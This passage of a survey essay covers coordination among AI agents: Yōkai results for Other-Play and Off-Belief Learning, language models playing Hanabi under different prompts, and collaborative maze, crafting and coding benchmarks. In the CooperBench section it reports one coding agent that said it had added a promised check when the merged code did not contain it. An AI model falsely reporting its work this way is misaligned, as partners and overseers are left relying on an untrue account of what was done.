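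On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, then moves one card so that all the cards stay connected. The player then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. The other players see which cards the player looked at, but not their colours.

A hint card shows one or more colours. Placing it on a card suggests that the card has one of those colours. It also locks the card, so nobody can look at it or move it again. A player may place a hint on a card whose colour it doesn't show, whereas hints in Hanabi are always true.

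Moving a card can also convey information. Suppose Ben remembers that a card is blue. Ann looks at that card and a second one, then moves the blue card next to the second. Ben can infer that the second card is also blue, even though he has never seen it, if he assumes that Ann was grouping the two cards and not just moving one out of the way.

### The score and the decision to stop

The game ends when the team has placed all its hint cards. A player can also end it at the start of a turn, before looking at any cards. If every colour is grouped, the score is

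S = 5 × hint cards still face down + 2 × hint cards turned over but not placed + correct hints − wrong hints

The two-player game with nine cards has four hint cards. Turning one over lowers the possible score by 3 points, because a card worth 5 is then worth 2. Placing it correctly lowers the score by another point, and placing it wrongly lowers it by 3. A team that uses all four correctly scores only 4 points, while a team that stops immediately and happens to have a winning layout scores 20.

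Suppose after five turns the players have turned over three hint cards and placed two of them, one correctly and one wrongly. One hint card is still face down, and one is face up but not yet placed. If the next player ends the game and the colours are all grouped, the score is 5 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 − 1 = 7.

The player could take another turn before stopping and look at two more cards. If they also placed the spare hint correctly, the possible score would drop to 6. If this turn would make a win certain and a loss is worth nothing, stopping immediately is better only when the player is more than 6/7 (about 86%) sure that the colours are already grouped.

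The software gives a losing team a small penalty instead of a score. The team loses one point for stopping early, one for each colour that is not grouped, and one for each wrong hint. Without a penalty for losing, agents could avoid losing points for wrong hints by never trying to win.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also measure successful early ending, the share of all games that a team ends early and wins. If a team ends 80 of 100 games early and wins 60 of those 80, its rate is 80% × 75% = 60%. These two percentages help to explain a low rate. A team that rarely ends games early is too cautious, and a team that often ends them early and loses is guessing or has misunderstood the position.

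### How the best Hanabi methods performed

The main tests use nine cards and give agents a memory aid that keeps showing them the colours of cards they have looked at, even after the cards move. The table shows two-player results, averaged over 12 training runs. Each cell gives the self-play result, then the cross-play result.

| Training | Average score | Games ended early | Early endings that won | Successful early endings |
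|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7.5 / 1.6 | 89% / 35% | 92% / 50% | 89% / 18% |
| High-entropy PPO | 7.5 / 4.1 | 96% / 68% | 99% / 69% | 95% / 50% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 / 4.8 | 90% / 75% | 93% / 83% | 84% / 63% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 4.0 / 2.3 | 76% / 56% | 83% / 76% | 68% / 43% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 / 2.8 | 87% / 66% | 89% / 78% | 77% / 53% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | 4.8 / 2.5 | 89% / 61% | 90% / 75% | 80% / 47% |

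High-entropy agents almost always stopped at the right time with their own partners. With agents from other runs, they stopped early less often and lost 31% of the games in which they stopped early. In two-player Hanabi, the same approach scored only 0.03 points lower in cross-play than in self-play.

The methods also rank differently in Yōkai. In Hanabi, high-entropy PPO has the best cross-play score, followed by Off-Belief Learning and then Other-Play. In Yōkai, Other-Play comes first and Off-Belief Learning last.

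The evidence for this reversal is stronger for Off-Belief Learning than for high-entropy PPO. Other-Play leads level-4 Off-Belief Learning by 2.0 points, about six times the standard error of the difference. It leads high-entropy PPO by only 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.8, so those two could easily be equally good. The high-entropy runs varied much more than the Other-Play runs.

The winning Other-Play agents also relied on an entropy coefficient of 0.05, the same value the record-setting agents used in two-player Hanabi. With it, they averaged 4.8 in cross-play. Other-Play averaged 1.1 at 0.01 and didn't learn to play at 0.08. Ordinary PPO, which doesn't use relabelling, averaged 1.6 at 0.05, so neither relabelling nor that coefficient was enough alone. These cross-play tests vary only the seed, but Other-Play agents in Yōkai also stayed compatible across the implementations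 that Wolski and colleagues compared.

Forkel and colleagues found that the gap in Yōkai closes only when the entropy coefficient is so high that agents can no longer learn to play effectively. This resembles the higher-penalty version of the cat-and-dog game, where the randomness needed to prevent conventions also made cooperation unprofitable.

In the three-player game, ordinary PPO averaged 7.8 points in self-play but 0.2 in cross-play, and Other-Play averaged 3.0 and 1.2. High-entropy PPO averaged 0.9 in both because its agents ended every game on the first step.

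A team that always stopped immediately would get the same score. Three cards of each of three colours can be arranged in a square of nine in 1,680 ways. Every colour is already grouped in 60 of them, so the team would win one game in 28. With three players, an immediate win is worth 25 points, so the average score would be 25/28, or about 0.9.

With four players, every method averaged less than one point in self-play. Ordinary PPO also failed in the two-player game with 16 cards. Testing cross-play is of little use when agents can't yet play with their own partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore recommend the nine-card version with the memory aid for research on zero-shot coordination.

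They argue that the gaps in the smaller games come from coordination and not from general difficulty, because agents do well in self-play. But in Overcooked, unfamiliar states also produced good self-play and poor cross-play. Their experiments did not include the test with saved starting states, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from conventions.

The results for level-1 Off-Belief Learning give some reason to think conventions are not the only cause of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Accurate training would in theory give every run the same policy, but the agents averaged 4.0 in self-play and 2.3 in cross-play. At least some of that difference must come from imperfect training.

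### Why the methods are harder to apply

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. This list is simple in Hanabi, where relabelling the colours prevents most private codes. In Yōkai, agents can also form conventions about places. For example, two agents might always collect the first colour they find in the top-left corner. Relabelling the colours doesn't prevent this convention, even though another pair could just as well use the bottom-right corner.

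Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore also rotated the board separately for each player. With six colour arrangements and four rotations, each player could see the game in 24 ways. The table shows the results of using only some of these.

| Symmetries used | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Colours only | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Rotations only | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Both | 6.6 | 4.8 |

If Other-Play had relabelled only the colours, as it does in Hanabi, it would have had the best self-play score of the three but a cross-play score of 2.1. It would have ranked below high-entropy PPO and Off-Belief Learning instead of above them.

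Even the longer list is incomplete. It contains only rotations of the board, but mirroring the board leaves the rules unchanged too. Agents can also base conventions on what happened earlier in the game, as in Treutlein and colleagues' game of repeating or switching levers.

Off-Belief Learning does not need a list of symmetries, but it needs much more computation in Yōkai than in Hanabi. Each simulation runs until the same player acts again, which takes two steps in two-player Hanabi. A turn in Yōkai has four steps (two looks, a move and a hint), so the simulation takes eight steps with two players and would take 12 with three. Ruhdorfer and colleagues reduced the number of games running at once from 1,024 to 256 to fit the training into memory. They tested the method only with two players.

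The method also has less grounded information in Yōkai than in Hanabi. A level-1 agent treats past hints as random, but in Hanabi even a random hint is true, so the agent learns something from it. In Yōkai, a random player could place any hint on any unlocked card, so the agent learns nothing about the card's colour from the hint. It can rely only on the cards it has looked at. This may help explain its low score in self-play.

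Higher levels can learn to infer more from a partner's choices, and their self-play scores rose slightly, but their cross-play scores did not rise consistently. Ruhdorfer and colleagues did not determine why.

### What the agents know about the cards

Ruhdorfer and colleagues used linear probes to test whether agents lose track of the cards when they play with unfamiliar partners. A linear probe is a simple program that predicts a particular fact from the numbers inside a neural network. For each agent, the researchers trained probes on 80% of its self-play games to predict the colour of the card at each position, then tested them on the remaining self-play games and on cross-play games.

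The probes predicted colours better than chance in self-play and were less accurate in cross-play. They did better than chance on cards the agent had not looked at only when the agent was trained with Other-Play or Off-Belief Learning. Those agents seem to have inferred some colours from other evidence, such as their partners' hints and moves.

The drop in cross-play is consistent with agents misunderstanding unfamiliar partners, but the probes could also be the cause. They were trained on self-play, so they may be less accurate when an unfamiliar partner puts the network in an unusual state, even if the network still contains the information.

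Memory is a separate problem. Without the memory aid, the standard Other-Play agents scored 0.0 even in self-play. A network designed to remember more reached only 0.3.

People played without the aid and did much better. Five participants played 25 two-player games in different pairs and averaged 5.7 points, more than any method scored in cross-play but less than the best agents scored in self-play with the aid. They ended 65% of the games early and won all of those. The sample is very small, and each pair had a practice round and then five games together, so the players had time to learn each other's habits.

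### What each game demands

| Game | Hidden information | Hints | Memory | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | each player's own cards | always true, limited by tokens; the choice of hint can carry extra meaning | light by default, because the software tracks what hints have revealed | players take turns and choose when to hint, discard or risk a play |
| Overcooked | nothing | none needed, though movements can show a cook's plans | little, because the current state of the kitchen is visible | both cooks act at once and must avoid blocking each other |
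| OvercookedV2 | the recipe, and anything outside a cook's view, including the partner | objects and movements whose meaning depends on a convention; in some kitchens, a button that reveals the recipe at a cost | the recipe and whatever has gone out of view | both cooks act at once and may have to wait for information or pay for it |
| Yōkai | the colours of cards a player has not looked at | may show several colours and may be wrong; moves also carry information | the colours of cards that change position, unless the software supplies them | players take turns and must decide when they know enough to stop |

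## How well do language models play Hanabi, and what does their score measure?

The agents described so far learned Hanabi by playing it, copied recorded games or followed hand-written rules. A language model can play without being trained specifically on Hanabi. On each turn, it receives a description of the position and a list of legal moves, and chooses one of those moves. The large amounts of text it was trained on may include Hanabi strategy guides, so it may have learned conventions that no self-play agent would discover.

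In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, with 17 models in teams of two to five players. Each team consisted of separate copies of one model, so the main results are self-play scores. Each model played ten games at each team size, with the same ten shuffles used for every model. Under the lenient scoring used, a team that lost its third life kept its points.

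### Three ways to describe a position

The researchers wrote three prompts (the texts a model receives before it answers) and named them after characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories.

| Information | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hints have directly shown about the model's own cards | supplied | supplied | supplied |
| What hints have ruled out | left out | supplied by the game software | the model must track it |
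| What teammates know about their cards | direct hints only | direct hints and what they rule out | the model must track it |
| Advice | a short list of priorities | a strategy guide and instructions to calculate probabilities | as in Sherlock |
| Earlier moves | none | none | moves since the model's last turn, with its own notes from that turn |

Suppose a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and a teammate points out the red card. In the Watson setting, the model sees only that the second card is red. In the Sherlock setting, it also sees that the first card is not red. In the Mycroft setting, the model has to work this out itself, write it down and carry it over to its next turn. If the player then discards the first card, the other cards move along one place, and the model has to update its notes to match. It has to keep track of the cards in this way throughout the game, and most models'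 games lasted more than 60 turns.

The Watson and Sherlock prompts leave out past moves, which limits what they can test. A model can see that one of its cards is known to be a 1, but not who gave the hint, when they gave it or what else they could have hinted at. Ben used such facts when he inferred that his red card was playable, and a finesse is hardly possible without them. Models given these prompts rely mostly on grounded information, plus whatever they can guess from the fact that someone chose to hint at a card.

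### The scores

Most reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, averaged more than 13 points with Watson, while most other models averaged below 10.

The best averages came with Sherlock. OpenAI's o3 led in two-player games with about 17.6, and xAI's Grok-3-mini led in three-player games (18.0) and four-player games (17.4). In five-player games, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both averaged just under 16. The order at the top is uncertain because each average covers only ten games. If scores had a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of each average would be about one point, which is larger than some of the leads (0.2 or 0.5 points).

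Specialised agents score much higher than language models, and private codes explain only part of their lead. The level-1 Off-Belief agents, which use only grounded information, averaged 20.9 with two players, about three points more than o3 despite stricter scoring. The language models could therefore have done much better without finding any hidden meaning in a hint.

Ramesh and colleagues also collected 80,699 games that people had logged on BoardGameGeek. The best models' scores were about the same as those in the weakest quarter of these games. But people choose which games to log, and other groups score lower. For example, the Board Game Arena players whose games Hu and colleagues used for training averaged 15.88 points.

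The 17 models date from 2024 and 2025, and an earlier version of the study, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, already reported on 17 models in 2025. These scores therefore do not show what models can do at the end of 2026. A search found no full-game scores for newer models.

Fukushima and colleagues tested the newest models with published Hanabi results in a side experiment, pairing GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6 with a hand-written program. Their software changed two rules and cut some games short, so the results cannot be converted into scores out of 25. GPT-5.4 lost 15 lives in 158 plays. GPT-5.4-mini lost 13 in 190, but only 4 in 171 when it wrote out its reasoning first.

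A model that is more capable overall is not necessarily better at coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested models on the cat-and-dog game, where paying to show a partner the pet is the better choice if the partner is a stranger. GPT-5.6 Sol did this far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### How much the test setup matters

DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 in two-player Hanabi on SPIN-Bench, a set of planning and social-reasoning tests that Yao and colleagues published in 2025. Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 for the same model with their simplest prompt. They could not find the cause of the difference because SPIN-Bench does not report how many games or which shuffles it used.

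Prompt wording probably does not explain the whole gap. Ramesh and colleagues built Sherlock from SPIN-Bench's prompt, and the original prompt worked better than Watson with Grok-3-mini. Invalid answers may have contributed. DeepSeek's models sometimes replied in the wrong format, and when that happens, the score depends on whether the test software asks again.

To measure the effect of the prompt alone, the researchers had Grok-3-mini play the same five-player shuffle ten times with each version.

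| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watson | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench | 14.5 |
| SPIN-Bench without the list of possible cards | 15.4 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

The averages differ by nearly four points, even though the model and the cards were the same throughout. One Watson game ended with only 3 points, and without it the Watson average would be 13.2. Grok-3-mini did slightly better without the list of what each card could be, so it probably made little use of the list. Sherlock restores the list and adds an instruction to calculate probabilities from it.

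A prompt that raises one model's score can lower another's. Switching from the Watson prompt to the longer Sherlock prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 4.4 points and o4-mini's by only 0.6, but lowered Grok-3's by 3.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 4.1. Every model without built-in reasoning except Mistral Medium 3 did worse with Sherlock. A benchmark with a single prompt would therefore rank models partly by how well that prompt suits them.

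The scores also depend on the scoring rule. Strict scoring would have hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro more than Grok-3-mini, because Gemini played boldly until it had lost two lives and sometimes lost the third before the deck ran out, while Grok consistently avoided losing lives. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* criticises the study for its lenient scoring and for relying on deductions from the game software. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in this study but 5.43 with the two-player human proxies, where scoring was strict and its partners followed their own conventions.

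### What skills go into the number

Some of the mistakes behind these scores come from misreading the position or the rules, and a better partner would not have prevented them. In one game, a model correctly identified the yellow 5 in its hand and the yellow 3 as the next card needed, but it played the 5 anyway and lost a life. In another, a model played a green 5 on a green 2 because it predicted a three-point gain.

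The models lost more points when they had to track the game state themselves, with Mycroft instead of Sherlock. On average, o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini about 2.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini about 3.7 each. This drop is only a rough measure of the effect of memory, because Mycroft also gives the model recent moves and its own earlier reasoning, which could help it.

o4-mini's notes show that it can lose information from earlier hints. In one game, it correctly recorded that three of its cards were neither yellow nor 2s, but on its next turn it listed 2 as possible for all three and yellow as possible for one of them.

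Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini grade such notes against the correct deductions in five-player games. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's own scored 0.25. These grades are less reliable than an exact count of the errors, which a short program could have made because the game software already had the right answers.

Errors in estimating probability are harder to separate from risk-taking. A model may lose a life because it miscalculated the chance that a card was playable, or because it calculated correctly and took the gamble. If models were given the exact probability for every card, the remaining differences in their scores would come from how much risk each accepts and how well it works with its team.

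Another experiment in the same study gives the clearest evidence about reading a partner's intentions. Several copies of a model each analysed the position from a different angle, and a final copy chose the move. One of the analysing copies reviewed past moves and guessed why teammates had made them. In two-player games, including this copy made the results erratic, with one game reaching 23 points and a few others ending below 10. The researchers removed it from the two-player version.

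A cleaner test of coordination would have software track the state, handle the memory and calculate the probabilities, then compare scores with and without a record of past moves. If the record doesn't improve scores, the models are not learning anything from their partners' choices. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) instead scores theory of mind separately.

### Training a small model

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1.

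Before training, the model did not apply Hanabi's central rule, that players cannot see their own cards. On the first turn of one game, it treated a hint as redundant on the grounds that its teammate already knew their own cards. It also incorrectly ruled out playing any card on an empty stack.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate moves by o3 and Grok-3-mini. It learned to point out 1s at the start, and its partner learned to play them, but its average score with Sherlock rose only from 4.8 to about 5.8.

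Reinforcement learning worked much better. Each move's reward was the rating, from −1 to 1, that o3 had given it. The small model then averaged 12.3 with Sherlock. Further training on Mycroft raised its average with that prompt from 1.7 to 8.3. It was then about three points behind o4-mini with either prompt. With Sherlock, it was 4.2 points ahead of GPT-4.1, the best of the larger models without built-in reasoning.

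The test used five new shuffles at each team size to avoid familiar games. The larger models had played other shuffles, so the comparison is approximate.

The small model's reward was based on o3's evaluation of each move, not the final score, so the model may have learned o3's habits along with the rules and sound judgement. Copies of the model would share any such habits, so their self-play score doesn't measure how much of the gain would remain with a partner trained without o3's evaluations.

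Some of the improvement carried over to another cooperative task. In a group guessing game, ten agents each name a number without seeing the others' choices, and the total has to match a hidden target. The group learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The trained model won 73.0% and 71.5% of games in two sets of 200, compared with 61.0% and 60.5% before training. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the trained model also got better at questions about the order of events in long texts, so it may have improved mainly at keeping track of what had happened.

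### Do mixed teams show flexible cooperation?

To test how models work with unfamiliar partners, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent in teams of o4-mini agents, using Mycroft. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams averaged about 13, roughly 1.7 points more than the o4-mini teams. Self-play agents such as SAD often do far worse than this with unfamiliar partners.

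Averaged over the four team sizes, Grok-3-mini held about 32% of the seats. If each seat contributed in proportion to its model's self-play score, the mixed teams would have gained about 1.2 points. They gained slightly more, so there is no sign that mixing the models caused misunderstandings.

This could happen even if the models don't adapt to their partners. If all players read hints literally and rarely attach extra meaning to them, a new partner has little to misread. Grok-3-mini also keeps better notes than o4-mini, so replacing one o4-mini with it should reduce the team's errors.

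The models may also have learned the same conventions from the same public texts, since experienced players publish their conventions online. Shared texts can make models compatible, but they can also lead one model to rely on a convention that its partner isn't using. GPT-5.2 was following a published convention, the Good Touch principle, when it misread Gemini 3 Pro's hint. In the small version of Hanabi those models played, most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions, often because the player receiving a hint relied on Good Touch and the player giving it did not.

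Flexible cooperation would require a model to change its play after seeing how its partner behaves. Ramesh and colleagues compared only final scores, so they could not detect such changes. They describe the evidence from the mixed teams as preliminary.

The choice of models also makes a loss from mixing hard to detect. If misunderstandings had lowered the mixed teams' average to about 11.5, a full point below the proportional estimate, it would still have been between the two self-play scores. Two models with equal self-play scores but different ways of playing would make a better test, because any drop below their shared average would count as a loss from mixing.

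### An agent that reads text but learned by playing

Agents may also be compatible for reasons other than shared conventions from guides. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) trained R3D2, an agent that reads a text description of the game, as language models do, but learns Hanabi through self-play.

R3D2 is meant to be a single agent that can play in teams of any size. Most earlier agents could not do this, because their networks have a fixed set of inputs and outputs. A two-player game has 20 possible moves, while a five-player game has 48 (four plays, four discards and ten hints to each of four teammates). R3D2's network can handle a changing number of moves, so the team size can vary during training.

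R3D2 cooperated well with R3D2 agents it had not trained with, including some trained at other team sizes, and with agents trained by different algorithms. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute this to the more abstract description of the game and the network's design. If they are right, an agent can become compatible with others without training on human games.

Ramesh and colleagues report that R3D2 averages at least 20 points in self-play with two, three or four players and about 18 with five. At every team size, it outscores the best language model they tested. They also point out that language models' scores fall less as teams grow than specialised agents' cross-play scores, which drop from above 20 with two players to about 15 with five. However, the language models' scores start lower, so they have less room to fall.

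### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could start by disguising Hanabi, giving it another name and replacing its colours, ranks and usual terms with invented words while keeping the rules the same. Self-play scores might fall just because the description is harder to follow, so the useful measure is how far a mixed team falls below the proportional estimate. This shortfall should grow in the disguised game if mixed teams coordinate through published conventions, and stay about the same if the models read hints literally.

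A model might still recognise Hanabi from its rules. A stronger test would use a partner with an invented convention, such as "play the card to the left of the one I point out". The model would play a series of games with this partner and see a record of all earlier moves and results. In a second series, the partner would follow a published convention that conveys as much information as the invented one.

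| What the model relies on | With the published convention | With the invented convention |
|---|---|---|
| Literal hints | misses the extra meaning throughout | misses the extra meaning throughout |
| Conventions from its training text | understands from the first game | keeps misreading hints |
| Learning from its partner's play | understands early or learns during the series | learns during the series |

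Changing the invented convention halfway through would show whether the model can also drop a code that has stopped working.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tried simpler versions of both ideas in the cat-and-dog game. One test replaced the signals "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, and another translated the whole description into German. The payoffs stayed the same, but the models' choices changed. With coloured lights, GPT models became more willing to give up some of their payoff to show the pet, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B became less willing. Some models, when asked to write a program to play the game, matched pets to signals in alphabetical order. That rule can produce different matches in different languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

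Another of their games comes closer to the test with an invented convention. In each of its ten rounds, Alice sees which of two levers is correct and can press one of two buttons, which show Bob different signals. Neither player knows which button produces which signal, so they cannot use alphabetical order to settle the code. Alice can also give up 5 points to show Bob the correct lever, which is worth 10. Doing this every round earns a safe total of 50.

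Playing with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 82 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 77. To beat the safe total by that much, they must often have established a working code during the game. Pairs scored below the safe total in 8% of Grok's games and 14% of GPT-5.2's. Two copies of a model may try to set up a code in the same way, so these results do not show how two different models would do together. Pairing different models in this game would be an inexpensive way to test that before attempting the full experiment in Hanabi.

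## What is measured when the agents can talk to each other?

Hanabi players can communicate only through their moves, but most AI agents used for work can send each other messages. Talking would remove most of what makes Hanabi difficult, because players could name each other's cards. In the lever game, one player could say "pull the fourth lever", and both would score 1.

Partners who can talk still have to share the right facts, understand them in the same way and do what they agreed. People often fail to share the right facts. Social psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can find the best choice only by combining what each member knows privately. Suppose three people are choosing between job candidates A and B. All three know the same two strengths of A, and each knows a different strength of B. Each person sees A ahead by two to one, but together they know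 that B has three strengths to A's two. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups of language models fail in many of the same ways.

### The maze test

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 language models on mazes. Each maze is a six-by-six grid of text symbols, with walls in about 30% of the cells. The software makes two copies and hides about half the cells in each, so that the whole maze is visible only when the copies are combined. Two agents each get one copy and talk for up to 50 turns. They move one step at a time, only when both agree, and lose if they step into a wall. Nobody tells them how to describe the maze or who should lead.

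Another model then extracts the route from the conversation. The software checks this route under many coordinate systems so that the pair doesn't lose points for using an unusual notation. The main score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance left at the end. A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

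In one game between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent gave coordinates with the row first, but the second read them with the column first. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. They then agreed that (1,2) was a wall, although the first agent's map showed a clear path there. Hanabi players with different codes misread each other in a similar way, but these agents could have prevented the mistake with one sentence saying which coordinate came first.

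Agents also need to judge which of them is more likely to be wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and rejected a good move, Grok-3-mini pointed to what Gemini had said earlier, and Gemini corrected itself. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) argues that reliable teamwork may require agents to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret their partner's.

### Why the test needs a solo control

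A pair can fail because its members cooperate badly or because they are bad at mazes. Davidson and colleagues therefore also gave the mazes to single agents, once with the whole map and once with both incomplete copies, which contain the same information that a pair has between them.

Here is an example with invented success rates for two models.

| Setting | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole map | 60% | 98% |
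| One agent, both incomplete maps | 50% | 90% |
| Two agents, one incomplete map each | 45% | 60% |

Model Y's team scores higher than Model X's, but Y loses many more points to teamwork. Of Y's 38-point drop, 8 points come from having to combine two maps and 30 from having to do so with a partner. X loses only 5 points to teamwork, so its main weakness is solving mazes. A developer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that X needed more help with cooperation.

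### What happened in the mazes

About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze when given the whole map. About a third did significantly worse when given two incomplete maps. Almost all did worse still when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large for distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones.

The table shows some of the pairs, with the agent that spoke first listed first.

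| Pair | Average score | Mazes fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 and o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 54% |
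| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |

Mixed pairs usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception, though the margins of error overlap. Its low score with itself is partly a scoring problem, because the two copies sometimes split up to explore and the software couldn't follow them.

Pairs generally did better when the stronger model spoke first. o3 opened by writing out its whole map with labelled coordinates and asking about the hidden cells, while GPT-4.1-mini described only the cells next to the start. The second speaker tended to copy the first one's style, so o3 often stopped sharing its map when GPT-4.1-mini spoke first.

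To test how much the opening matters, the researchers let o3 start a game with a weaker model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of that model. A single message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both weaker models they tested. o3 had seen only its own incomplete map, so it could not have supplied the full route. When o3 instead joined a conversation already underway between two weaker models, it helped less the later it joined.

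In the solo comparison, a single agent proposed a complete route and could review it before submitting, whereas a pair had to commit to each step as soon as both agents agreed on it. Some of the gap may therefore come from having to move step by step. Researchers could check this by giving one agent both incomplete maps and making it commit to each move in turn.

The models also date from 2025, and the best of them did almost as well in collaboration as alone. GPT-5's performance dropped very little even on eight-by-eight and ten-by-ten mazes.

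### Larger teams and longer tasks

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. The agents have different skills and start in different places. Each agent takes one action per round, and a chat message counts as an action. The team has 25 to 55 rounds.

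The researchers also measured how much of a team's effort contributed to its success. A language model marks the action that completed the task, then works backwards, marking every earlier action that helped make a marked action possible. Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE) is the number of marked actions divided by the total, or zero if the task failed. In one crafting task, 12 of a team's 27 actions contributed, including a lumberjack's delivery of logs to a woodworker, so its CCE was 0.44.

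| Model | Tasks completed | CCE, all tasks | CCE, completed tasks | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 0.320 | 0.609 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 0.294 | 0.653 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 0.206 | 0.571 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 0.125 | – | 7.5 |

These are smaller or older models, so 52.0% is not the best that agents could do in late 2026.

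CCE over all tasks mostly reflects the success rate, because a failed task scores zero however useful the individual actions were. Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of even the best model's actions contribute to success, but that average includes the nearly half of Gemini's tasks that failed. When its teams succeeded, about 61% of their actions contributed. CCE over completed tasks is a better measure of wasted effort, and Claude Haiku 4.5 does slightly better on it than Gemini.

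Sending more messages did not reliably help. GPT-5 Mini sent the most and came third. The largest group of Gemini's communication errors (38%) were outdated or redundant messages, such as asking for sticks to make a staff that the wizard had already finished.

Without chat, Gemini's success rate fell to 22.9%. A single agent with every role and item completed 28.6% of tasks, but it probably also had far fewer actions before the deadline than a team. The apparent advantage of teams may therefore partly reflect their extra actions, so this is not the same kind of control as in the mazes. A closer equivalent would be one model that sees everything and chooses every character's actions.

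Shu and colleagues came closest to this by letting one agent read all the messages and coordinate the team, which raised success to 60.0%. The gain over ordinary teams may be smaller than it looks. Judging by the percentages, this test seems to have used only 35 tasks, and ordinary teams completed 54.3% of a 35-task subset. If both used the same subset, the team with a coordinator completed 21 tasks and ordinary teams completed 19.

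Even simple tasks can become difficult as teams grow. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, each agent holds part of a list, and the team must sort the whole list by exchanging messages. Success fell sharply as the number of agents increased, partly because agents followed different conventions or disagreed about when the task was finished.

### Coding agents that share a project

Software projects are a more practical test, because programs can check the finished work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The agents work in separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. The test software then merges their changes and checks both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent assigned both features.

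Messages made the agents' edits less likely to clash but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values to use.

The researchers reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent acted as if its partner were not doing the work the partner had clearly described. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner couldn't verify the claim because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

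*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the tests, the agents work for different people, who may not know about each other's requests. One person might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants it in descending order. Each agent may rewrite the same line and leave out the other's change. The researchers call such requests contradictory, although a single program can satisfy both. Complementary requests require two pieces of code to work together.

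| Arrangement | Contradictory requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with the best form of messaging | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, with messaging and both requests | 56% | 83% |

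On contradictory tasks, giving each agent its partner's exact request helped much more than messaging alone. Each agent then knew everything the single agent knew, so it could have done the whole job itself. With messaging alone, agents usually discussed the right subjects but often read messages too late or failed to act on them. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, for example because each agent left the merging to the other.

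Another control shows that coding skill was not the main problem. When agents could use the tests while they worked, a single agent succeeded on 98% of contradictory tasks. Two agents that were unaware of each other, each with the tests for its own request, succeeded on only 38%.

### When agents must invent a way to talk

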